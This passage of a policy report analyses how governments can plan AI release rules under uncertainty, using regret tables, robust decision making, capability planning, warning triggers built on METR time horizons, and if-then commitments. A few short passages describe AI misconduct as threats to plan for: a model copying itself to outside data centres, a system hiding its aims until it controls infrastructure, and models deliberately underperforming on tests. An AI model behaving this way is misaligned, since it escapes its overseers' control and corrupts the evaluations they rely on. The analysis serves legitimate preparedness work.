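Open release is the best of the three policies when p is below 1/9 (about 11 per cent), staged release is best when p is between 1/9 and 5/9 (about 56 per cent), and restricted access is best above that. Two ministries that put the probability of D at 15 and 50 per cent can therefore agree on staged release without settling their dispute. If their figures were 1 and 40 per cent, the first would favour open release and the second staged release.

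### A flaw in the regret rule

Now someone adds a fourth policy, a halt on all models of this kind, with payoffs of −10, 0, −8 and 12. In A and C the halt gives up large benefits. In D it does well because it also stops other developers' dangerous models. The regrets change:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Staged release | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
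| Restricted access | 7 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Halt | 20 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 20 |

The rule doesn't select the halt, whose largest regret is 20. But it now ranks restricted access above staged release, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. The best result in D has risen from 0 to 12, which raises the largest regret from 4 to 16 for staged release and from 7 to 12 for restricted access.

The halt shows how much better D might go, which is a reason to take the halt seriously but a poor reason for switching to restricted access. If only A and D are possible, restricted access is not the best policy at any probability of D once the halt is available. Staged release does better when that probability is below about 53 per cent, and the halt does better when it is above.

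The flaw matters in politics because whoever writes the list of options can influence the result. An official who favours restricted access could add a halt that no minister would approve, just to tilt the result that way. Analysts can guard against this by including only policies that the government could adopt, and by checking whether the choice changes when they add or remove one.

Comparing worst cases avoids this problem, since a policy's worst payoff doesn't depend on which other policies are on the list. But that rule ignores all other payoffs, so it would still recommend restricted access even if open release were worth 1,000 in A, B and C.

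A single payoff can also determine which policy is chosen. In the original table with three policies, lowering the payoff of staged release in D from −4 to −8 would raise its largest regret to 8, and restricted access would be chosen instead. No analyst could confidently tell a payoff of −4 from one of −8.

### Robust decision making

Real policies have more than three variants, and the payoffs have to come from somewhere. *Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, uses a computer model to fill in a table with thousands of columns. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. It runs roughly as follows:

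1. The people involved agree on what they want to achieve, which policies they could adopt, which factors are uncertain, and how to model the connections between them.
2. Analysts run each proposed policy through many modelled futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. They find the conditions that distinguish the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
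4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, compare what the revision gains and costs, and run everything again.

Participants first ask what would make a policy fail, then discuss whether that could happen. This reverses the order of ordinary forecasting, so they don't have to agree on which future is likely before they start.

Step 3 is called *scenario discovery*. In the version Bryant and Lempert described in 2010, an algorithm looks for a "box" that contains many failures and few successes. A box is a range of values for each of a few factors. A good box has high *coverage* (the share of all failures that fall inside it) and high *density* (the share of futures inside it that are failures). It should also involve few factors, so that people can understand it.

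The formula for defenders' exposure from the section on access can serve as a very small model. Suppose a staged release of Kestrel fails if defenders are exposed for more than four months, meaning that

preparation time − head start > 4 months.

Preparation could take anything from 3 to 15 months, and the head start could be anything from 2 to 14 months. If analysts spread their modelled futures evenly over both ranges, the policy fails in about 28 per cent of them. Here are two boxes that an algorithm might find:

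| Box | Share of all futures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation over 9 months, head start under 8 | 25% | 87.5% | 78% |
| Preparation over 9 months, head start under 5 | 12.5% | 100% | 44% |

The first box catches most of the failures but includes some successes. The second contains only failures but misses more than half of all the failures. Either box describes a scenario that a health minister can understand, "slow repairs and an early open model". The analysts found this scenario by testing the policy instead of choosing it in a workshop.

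The government can now revise the policy. A repair programme that shortens preparation by three months cuts the share of failures from 28 to 12.5 per cent. If defenders also get the model two months earlier, the share falls below 6 per cent. The government then has to decide whether these measures are worth their cost.

The 28 per cent is a share of modelled futures, not a probability. If the analysts had assumed that preparation takes between 3 and 9 months, the policy would have failed in only about 6 per cent of futures, without any change in the real world. The boundary between futures where the policy fails and those where it works is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how the analysts chose which futures to model, although it still depends on the model being right.

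An early climate study described by Lempert applied the method at full scale to find the best mix of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The analysts' model had thirty uncertain inputs, and they selected 1,611 varied futures that all matched economic and energy history from 1950 to 2000. By the mid-twenty-first century, emissions in these futures differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Taxes with subsidies did best in most other cases, and did only slightly worse where taxes alone were better. The analysts then used a computer to search for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and found no plausible ones.

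### Has anyone done this for AI?

RAND uses this method in water planning, energy and coastal resilience, among other areas (*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, 2025). It has also applied the method to the economics of AI. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures, which differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how far different tasks in production depend on one another.

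The study distinguishes *horizontal* automation, in which machines take over tasks that people do, from *vertical* automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. All the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own. This result is typical of the method, which identifies one measure that works almost everywhere and the conditions that determine whether to use another.

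Sytsma measures success by growth and inequality, so the study doesn't help a developer decide whether to publish a model's parameters. No published analysis appears to have applied the full method to release or safety policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026) proposes building a shared model that could generate tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks would adapt the model to test their own plans. As of June 2026, Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

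The proposal lists ways it could backfire. If several think tanks test their plans on versions of the same model, they may all overlook the same danger, whereas groups that plan separately tend to make different mistakes. AI companies could also use a public model to predict what their critics will do. Drescher thinks both problems are manageable and worries more that think tanks might not have time to take part.

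Building a credible model is probably the bigger obstacle. The climate analysts could discard any version that failed to reproduce fifty years of history, but no such record exists for how AI capability affects cooperation between states. Analysts can at least run the model twice, once assuming that AI progress drives states apart and once assuming that it brings them together. If a release policy succeeds in both runs, the decision doesn't depend on which assumption is right, and if it succeeds in only one, the government knows which assumption the policy relies on. The analysts still can't test a policy against a connection that none of them thought to include.

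### What a government must be able to do

A government can learn from scenarios without a computer model by asking what it would have to do in each one. Defence and emergency planners call this *capability-based planning*. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI. A "capability" is something a government can do, such as cutting off the computers running a dangerous model.

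They object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. For AI, nobody can reliably estimate how likely the risks are. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

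The alternative begins with a story. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers in a commercial data centre. Nobody needs to know how likely this is to ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the data centre switch the machines off. Mengesha and colleagues turn such questions into a procedure:

1. Choose the classes of crisis. The pilot uses loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.
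2. For each class, choose three features with two possible values, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. If several fit, take the more severe.
3. List government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models".
4. For every capability and scenario, ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
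5. Apply a decision rule, and count the scenarios in which each capability passes.

Step 2 is a small version of the morphological analysis used to build the UK scenarios, and is meant to keep the choice of scenarios from deciding the outcome. In an older American exercise, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

The decision rules in step 5 reflect different attitudes, as the rules for Kestrel did:

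| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps, and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps, has no substitute, and the scenario threatens humanity's existence |

("No-regret" has a looser meaning here than in the decision table. A capability can pass this test even if the same money would do more good elsewhere.)

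The team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Coordination seems to help in many crises but rarely to end them. Organising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which organising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models passed in 32 per cent, more than any other capability.

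If that pattern held in a full study, a government could start on coordination before agreeing how cautious to be. Two inexpensive steps, both suggested by Mengesha and colleagues, are naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist.

The pilot also suggests that some preparation is all-or-nothing. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities, and existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks. These are a few people's judgements about events that have never happened, and the researchers consider the rankings tentative.

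Mengesha and colleagues argue that Britain's official risk register misses sudden AI crises because it requires a likelihood estimate and treats AI as a long-term trend. They also criticize *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible worlds without working out what the government must be able to do in them, though they acknowledge that exploring the worlds may be a necessary first step. This second criticism accurately describes the five narratives, but the Government Office for Science deliberately left departments to work out what the scenarios meant for their own work.

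To connect the two exercises, the team checked its crisis scenarios against the five UK worlds and found that each crisis could occur in at least two of them, sometimes in a weaker form. But most of the scenarios fit Take-Off much better than Slow Burn. A minister who expects Slow Burn could reasonably object that the list of capabilities prepares the country for a future the minister considers unlikely.

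Counting scenarios doesn't completely avoid judgements about likelihood, either. Every scenario has the same weight, so adding ten more cyberattack scenarios would raise the ranking of the capabilities that deal with cyberattacks. The researchers admit this, and also point out that the method ranks priorities but doesn't set a budget or show when to start spending, which requires some form of monitoring.

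### The health department's stress test

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care used the 2026 scenarios to test its strategies. In the case study that the Government Office for Science published with the scenarios, the department treats high AI capability as given. It reasons that advanced AI will exist in any case, and that the question for health and care is how the UK deploys, governs and benefits from it.

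The department therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It redefined the other drivers to suit its work. Cooperation, for example, came to include whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad. It then extended each scenario further into the future and compared their effects on patients, staff, the health and care systems, and equity. Clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry gave interviews about whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing, and the department revised the scenarios in response.

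The case study describes this method but reports no results. Readers can't tell which strategies failed in which future, or whether the department changed any of them.

Fixing one driver saves a lot of work, but it can change which policy looks best. Treating high capability as given in the Kestrel table removes A and B. Among the original three policies, staged release still has a largest regret of 4, but restricted access drops from 7 to 3 because its regret of 7 was in A. Restricted access is then the best policy under the regret rule, even though the payoffs in C and D haven't changed.

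The department's selection also removed low adoption, along with low capability. Adoption scores 4 or 5 in all three remaining scenarios, so none of them includes a health service that hardly uses AI, unless the department added one when it adapted them. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps AI out of some sensitive uses, including in healthcare. A plan that relies on AI to relieve a staff shortage would fail in that world, and it could also fail with much more capable systems if patients distrusted them. Open Frontier would have let the department test whether hospitals could withstand automated cyber campaigns lasting for weeks.

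A department with limited time could still have good reasons to concentrate on the most demanding futures. It would lose little by testing its final plan against the two omitted scenarios.

### Resilience and rival world views

People who disagree about AI often differ on several drivers at once, and their positions on these drivers together form a world view. In a study of AI and jobs, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes three camps. The "patient" expect technical limits and slow-moving companies to delay change, the "excited" expect growth to create many new jobs, and the "alarmed" expect AI to take over some people's work entirely. The Endowment looks for policies that make sense whichever camp is right.

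Narayanan and Kapoor attempted something similar for AI risk in general in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come fast. Others expect uncontrollable systems to arrive within a few years. Policies designed for one view can do damage if the other is correct. For example, confining powerful models to a few companies looks prudent to someone who fears that a single bad model could be catastrophic, but if AI is a normal technology, this restriction concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

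They therefore recommend *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Their suggestions include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and helping defenders adopt AI. Much of this would be useful whichever view is right.

The Kestrel table partly supports the argument. Resilience work can prepare defenders who would otherwise be unprepared. Under staged release, that adds 3 units if capability is modest (from 5 to 8) and 12 if it is high (from −4 to 8). A successful programme that used up 2 units would still produce a net gain in both cases, so people with opposite views of AI's progress could support it. Under restricted access, the same change adds 5 units if capability is high but loses 1 if it is modest, so resilience work isn't a good choice under every release policy.

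The main objection is that recovery takes time and requires survivors. A society learns to resist phishing through repeated attacks, but it can't learn this way from a harm that is sudden and irreversible, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. Suppose each serious incident has a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible. After fifty incidents, the chance that at least one was irreversible is about 39 per cent, however well society recovered from the others. Only preventing incidents, or making each one less likely to become irreversible, would lower that figure.

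Some resilience measures also help with prevention. A good reporting system, for example, may reveal a dangerous tendency while it is still doing minor damage. This works if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. A system that hid its aims until it controlled critical infrastructure, as in Take-Off, would give little or no such warning. Mengesha and colleagues rated loss of control as the hardest kind of crisis to improvise a response to, which offers limited support for this concern.

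Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a sudden catastrophe of this kind is unlikely, because people hand over control gradually and can keep checks in place along the way. They may be right, but the other side disputes this. A policymaker can accept their argument that resilience is worthwhile without sharing their world view, but their argument that resilience is enough depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor count competition and open models as sources of resilience, while people who fear an uncontrollable system see both as dangers. A government that is unsure who is right can pay for incident reporting and faster software repairs without taking sides. It can't stay neutral in the same way on the open release of models, because it can't undo a release.

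## Changing policy in time: warning signs and triggers

A government can begin with a release policy that it can still tighten, such as staged release, and decide in advance what would make it change that policy. Planners call this *adaptive planning*. It works only if the warning comes early enough for the response to take effect. Because AI improves quickly, the government may have to act while the measured capability is still far below the dangerous level.

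### The parts of an adaptive plan

RAND developed a method of adaptive planning for the US Army, which was trying to look up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from an organisation's existing plan instead of a forecast:

1. Find the important assumptions, meaning claims about the future whose failure would force a significant change of plan. (Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes them as "load-bearing".)
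2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period, and how.
3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which help keep the assumption true.
5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

One example is a gas platform that the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell considered building for billions of dollars. The plan relied on gas prices staying high, but they could fall if European countries dropped their informal 35 per cent limit on the Soviet share of their gas market. Shell's planners therefore watched for relations between the Soviet Union and NATO to improve, and listed politicians whose rise would be a sign of this, including Mikhail Gorbachev. In the meantime, Shell hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and by not buying other oil companies at high prices.

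*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the signpost from the *trigger*, the value at which a prepared action begins. It also defines a *tipping point*, where the current policy stops meeting its objectives. The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because the next action takes time. Planners need only a rough date for the tipping point, for example that it will probably come in about 50 years, and no sooner than 40.

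A trial plan for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam that protects the Dutch lowlands from the sea, shows how a plan can connect assumptions, triggers and actions. It assumes that the renovated dam will be strong enough. If the dam's chance of failure rises to 1 in 5,000 a year, engineers raise its top. If the chance falls to 1 in 12,000, they can remove part of the outer core and add natural barriers.

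Nobody can observe a 1-in-5,000 chance directly, so the plan needs a signpost. The rate of average sea level rise clearly shows the danger from a rising sea, but it would barely change if storms grew fiercer, which could also overwhelm the dam. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, reveals both dangers. Setting the trigger somewhere between 2.3 and 2.6 metres gives the lowest expected cost. A lower trigger leads to unnecessary building, and a higher one leaves people unprotected for longer.

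A fall in the danger is harder to detect than a rise. With readings from one measuring station, no trigger for the second action keeps both false alarms and misses rare. Adding four neighbouring stations helps, but some risk of error remains. A government should likewise expect to need more evidence to loosen its rules on AI than to tighten them.

For a model like Kestrel, the assumption might be that hospitals will finish their repairs before attackers get an equally capable model. The signpost could be the best model's score on a hacking test, and the prepared action could be a nine-month emergency repair programme.

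### How early the trigger must be

Dewar and colleagues decide whether an action can wait by first asking whether there will be any warning that the assumption is failing. If there will be, the action can wait as long as the warning leaves enough time to complete it. If there won't be, the action can wait if it would still be quick enough after the assumption had failed. Otherwise, the planner should consider acting now.

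For a capability that grows at a steady rate, simple arithmetic gives the latest safe moment. If a response takes L months and the measured capability doubles every T months, the capability doubles L/T times during the response. The trigger therefore has to be that many halvings below the dangerous level D:

trigger = D × 2^(−L/T).

The time needed, L, includes every delay between a change in the world and a finished response. If officials get new test results only every three months, a nine-month response may need twelve months:

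| Doubling time | Trigger for a 9-month response | Trigger with 3 months' delay in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 41% of the dangerous level | 30% |
| 4 months | 21% | 13% |
| 89 days | 12% | 6% |

Actions that take longer need earlier triggers. If capability doubles every four months, a ministry that can restrict access within a month can wait until capability reaches 84 per cent of the dangerous level. A two-year programme to replace hospital control systems would have to begin while capability is below 2 per cent of that level, which in practice means now.

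The formula assumes that growth is steady and that the measure tracks danger. Suppose a government needs nine months to respond, expects the measure to double every seven months, and sets its trigger at 41 per cent. If the measure actually doubles every four months, the government gets only about five months of warning.

Growth may also speed up after the trigger fires. METR estimated that development at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the doubling time fell from four months to two just after a trigger at 21 per cent, the warning time would shrink from nine months to four and a half.

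### METR's task horizons

The best-known measure of growth in AI capability is METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The system's 50 per cent horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long the system can work unsupervised.

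Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on which years they cover. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. A government choosing a trigger from these figures has to decide whether the recent growth rate will last.

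The measure also became unreliable for the strongest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system fails half the time, testers need to observe enough failures. When a system passes nearly all the tasks, small changes in the data can change the estimate greatly.

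Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours and responding takes nine months. The trigger for starting the response would be a horizon of about 16 hours if horizons double every seven months, 8 hours if they double every four months, and 5 hours if they double every 89 days. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the model had already passed the two lower triggers. But that estimate doesn't distinguish between a horizon of 17 hours, just past the highest trigger, and one of 45 hours, which would already be dangerous.

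METR published new results on 20 November. Introducing them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks extend the range in which a trigger can work, but the weak results on judgement show that a single time horizon cannot represent all the abilities AI research needs.

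Changes to the test can move a trigger even if the models stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated recent horizons, cutting some of them by up to 20 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent cut delays a trigger by about 1.3 months. A rule therefore has to specify which version of the test it relies on and what happens when a new version replaces it.

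The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes progress over the easier range may overstate how fast later progress will be.

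Errors in the measure can make a trigger fire too early or too late. If Naam is right that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, a trigger based on METR's tests will produce false alarms. But METR publishes time horizons for only some public models, so a developer may already be using a more capable system internally when the trigger fires.

### Signposts for the other drivers

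Like the average sea level at the Afsluitdijk, a capability score can stay the same while another danger grows, as it would in Kestrel's two worlds.

The other drivers also change which level is dangerous. Suppose hospitals that install fixes slowly are in danger once the horizon reaches 40 hours, while well-prepared hospitals can cope until it reaches 160. If a response takes nine months and the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger is about 8 hours for the slow hospitals and 34 for the well-prepared ones. Good preparation delays the trigger by two doublings, or eight months.

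These signposts could cover the drivers that a capability score misses:

| Driver | Possible signpost | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Months by which open models trail closed ones on hacking tests | The lag depends on the test, and one release can close it overnight |
| Access | Hours an expert needs to get round a model's safeguards | A method that one expert publishes may then work for everyone |
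| Cooperation | Share of leading developers that pass a common outside audit | The audit may be undemanding |
| Cooperation | Whether states use their incident channel, and how fast they reply | Silence can mean safety or distrust |
| Defence | Share of hospitals that install urgent fixes within 30 days | Hospitals may report fixes they haven't tested |

The strength of safeguards can change quickly enough to be worth tracking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested, so this signpost measures the effort an attack requires but cannot show that a model is secure.

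Cooperation is harder to track. Dewar and colleagues found that technological signposts, such as a demonstration of a new weapon, were fairly clear, but political ones were not. When planners imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, they couldn't name a single event that would prove it had happened, so they had to weigh many small signs for and against. A single meeting between American and Chinese officials would also be weak evidence of cooperation on AI.

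### A compound rule and its errors

A government could combine these signposts in a rule for models like Kestrel. It would start the nine-month repair programme and limit new models to vetted users once the hacking score reached 21 per cent of the dangerous level, provided that at least two of three warnings were present:

- Open models trail the best closed one by less than nine months.
- At least one leading developer has not passed the common audit.
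- Fewer than 80 per cent of hospitals install urgent fixes within 30 days.

Suppose the capability trigger fires in 90 per cent of futures that turn out to be dangerous and in 40 per cent of those that turn out to be safe. Each of the other warnings appears in 80 per cent of dangerous futures and 30 per cent of safe ones. If all four are independent of one another within each group, the invented figures give these errors:

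| Condition for acting | Misses per 100 dangerous futures | False alarms per 100 safe futures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 10 | 40 |
| Capability and at least one warning | 11 | 26 |
| Capability and at least two warnings | 19 | 9 |
| Capability and all three warnings | 54 | 1 |

Requiring one warning removes about a third of the false alarms and adds hardly any misses. Requiring all three warnings would be a serious mistake unless false alarms were extremely harmful.

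The best choice depends on how bad each error is and how common dangerous futures are. If one future in five is dangerous, requiring two warnings is best when a miss is less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring one warning is best when a miss is between about 8 and 76 times as bad, and above that the government should act on capability alone. So someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe could reasonably reject the compound rule for the most extreme capabilities, even though capability alone is a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

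The rule is less useful when the warnings depend on each other. If rivalry caused all three, so that they always appeared together, it would make no difference whether the rule required one, two or three. Each version would miss 28 of every 100 dangerous futures and raise false alarms in 12 of every 100 safe ones. Signposts with different causes are therefore more useful than several that measure the same thing.

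The rule also needs an override for sudden changes. If a developer publishes an equally capable model, waiting for next quarter's hospital figures makes no sense. The government could add a second, higher capability trigger that starts the response regardless of the other signposts.

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is an early general statement of this approach for AI. An *if-then commitment* has the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays the model if they aren't. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does, and developers don't have to put the safeguards in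 place until then.

The commitments have had mixed results. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. But by the time Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, it had dropped its general promise to pause, so meeting the threshold no longer triggered an automatic delay. Outsiders could also recognise that the threshold had been met. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed it.

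Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This supports the objection that people renegotiate triggers when they reach them. Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because nobody can foresee the context in which a threshold will matter. They still want concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

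A mandatory review is easier to stick to than an automatic halt, but it can also become a way of doing nothing. To prevent this, a government could have the prepared action start after 30 days unless a minister publishes reasons for stopping it, which would still leave room to respond to new circumstances. It would also help to fund the action in advance and to let someone other than the developer declare that the trigger has been met. If the first steps are smaller, everyone has less reason to dispute the measurement that triggers them.

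Developers who face costly safeguards have a reason to test less rigorously or to stop just below a threshold. Models could also distort results. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform on tests when prompted to, though it found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously in data up to October 2025. Dewar and colleagues recommend signposts that are hard to fake. For instance, a developer has little influence over how quickly hospitals install fixes, and an outside tester can keep its tasks secret. But hospitals could also game their installation figures if they get money for meeting a target.

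Some harms give no usable warning. Dewar and colleagues treat the surprising effectiveness of anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as a reason to hedge immediately against such changes. A stolen model or a system that hides its aims could also do serious damage before any warning sign appeared. Governments can't wait for a trigger before protecting against these cases, so they need to isolate critical systems and practise emergency shutdowns beforehand. Developers also have to check the conditions for open release before publishing a model, because they can't recall the copies afterwards.

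## Does planning for several futures improve decisions?

Writing scenarios, testing policies against them and watching for triggers takes officials months, which is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions than a good forecast or an ordinary meeting would. Results alone can't show whether it does, because a careful plan can fail through bad luck, and successful organisations may simply be better able to afford scenario planning. Researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether people choose differently after using scenarios.

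### Experiments on choices

In the experiment closest to the methods of the last two sections, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) asked people to recommend a fisheries management strategy that met several goals under great uncertainty. Everyone used software to explore a large set of strategies, but one group worked with scenarios and the other with forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainty, apparently because it paid more attention to the worst futures.

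Whether those choices were better depends on how much weight the worst futures deserve. Someone who wants the best average result might call them too cautious.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a loss instead of a gain. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. People who have just followed an elaborate procedure may overrate the decisions they reached with it.

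In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to change a strategy that had stopped working. Imagining several scenarios helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three experiments with the kind of people who advise on real decisions. American transport agencies invited company owners, logistics executives and government planners to judge investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. In the first two experiments, each expert:

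1. answered a questionnaire about the investments,
2. read one scenario and discussed it with others who had the same one,
3. judged the investments for that scenario and answered the questionnaire again,
4. heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios and answered it a third time.

Between the first and last questionnaires, 55 per cent of the judgements changed at a state transport department and 69 per cent at an ocean port. Overall confidence hardly changed, averaging 81 per cent at the port both before and after. In earlier experiments, confidence fell among business students but rose among psychology students.

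Experts who worked with a single scenario shifted towards investments that suited it. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their own scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements.

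In the third experiment, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure:

| Option | Before the scenarios | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Set aside money for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This shift matters most for AI policy, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. None of the three experiments had a control group, so a day of discussion among experts might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The questionnaire described how flexible each option was, which may have led the experts towards the expected answer. The statistical test treated 351 answers before and 351 after as independent, although they came from 27 people. If a handful of experts changed their minds about most kinds of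 infrastructure, the result would look stronger than it is.

### From fisheries and roads to AI

None of these experiments concerned AI policy, and none tracked the consequences of a decision. But the habits they address, such as planning for one expected future, are common enough that some of the benefit probably transfers. If scenarios make officials prefer flexible options, as happened with the transport experts, officials would probably favour staged release over publishing a model's parameters, because a government can still tighten a staged release but cannot undo publication. The same preference could do harm if it led a ministry to delay a two-year repair programme to keep its options open.

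Transport experts could judge fairly well whether a given railway would be useful in a given future. AI experts often disagree about the causal model, so two panels might reach opposite conclusions about the same release policy in the same scenario. Release policies also differ from fisheries plans because rivals may respond to them, for example by racing to publish an open-weight model.

Organisations also have to use the scenarios, and many don't. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 24 large Australian companies that reported on climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about their assumptions or how the scenarios had informed strategy, and only some showed a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. The study calls this "box-ticking". The European Union's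 code of practice for AI could have the same problem, since it asks developers to write risk scenarios but lets them choose their own.

Leaders may also reject a scenario because it is unwelcome. In 2005, the new head of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Senior managers, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, replaced the scenarios with their own at a retreat in 2006. The idea of partnership survived in later discussions and led to alliances with industry. In 2020, a private company, SpaceX, flew NASA astronauts to the space station.

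The managers dismissed something important that the scenarios had described. But the study's lead researcher had spent more than three decades at NASA, and nobody can know whether the centre would have found its partners anyway.

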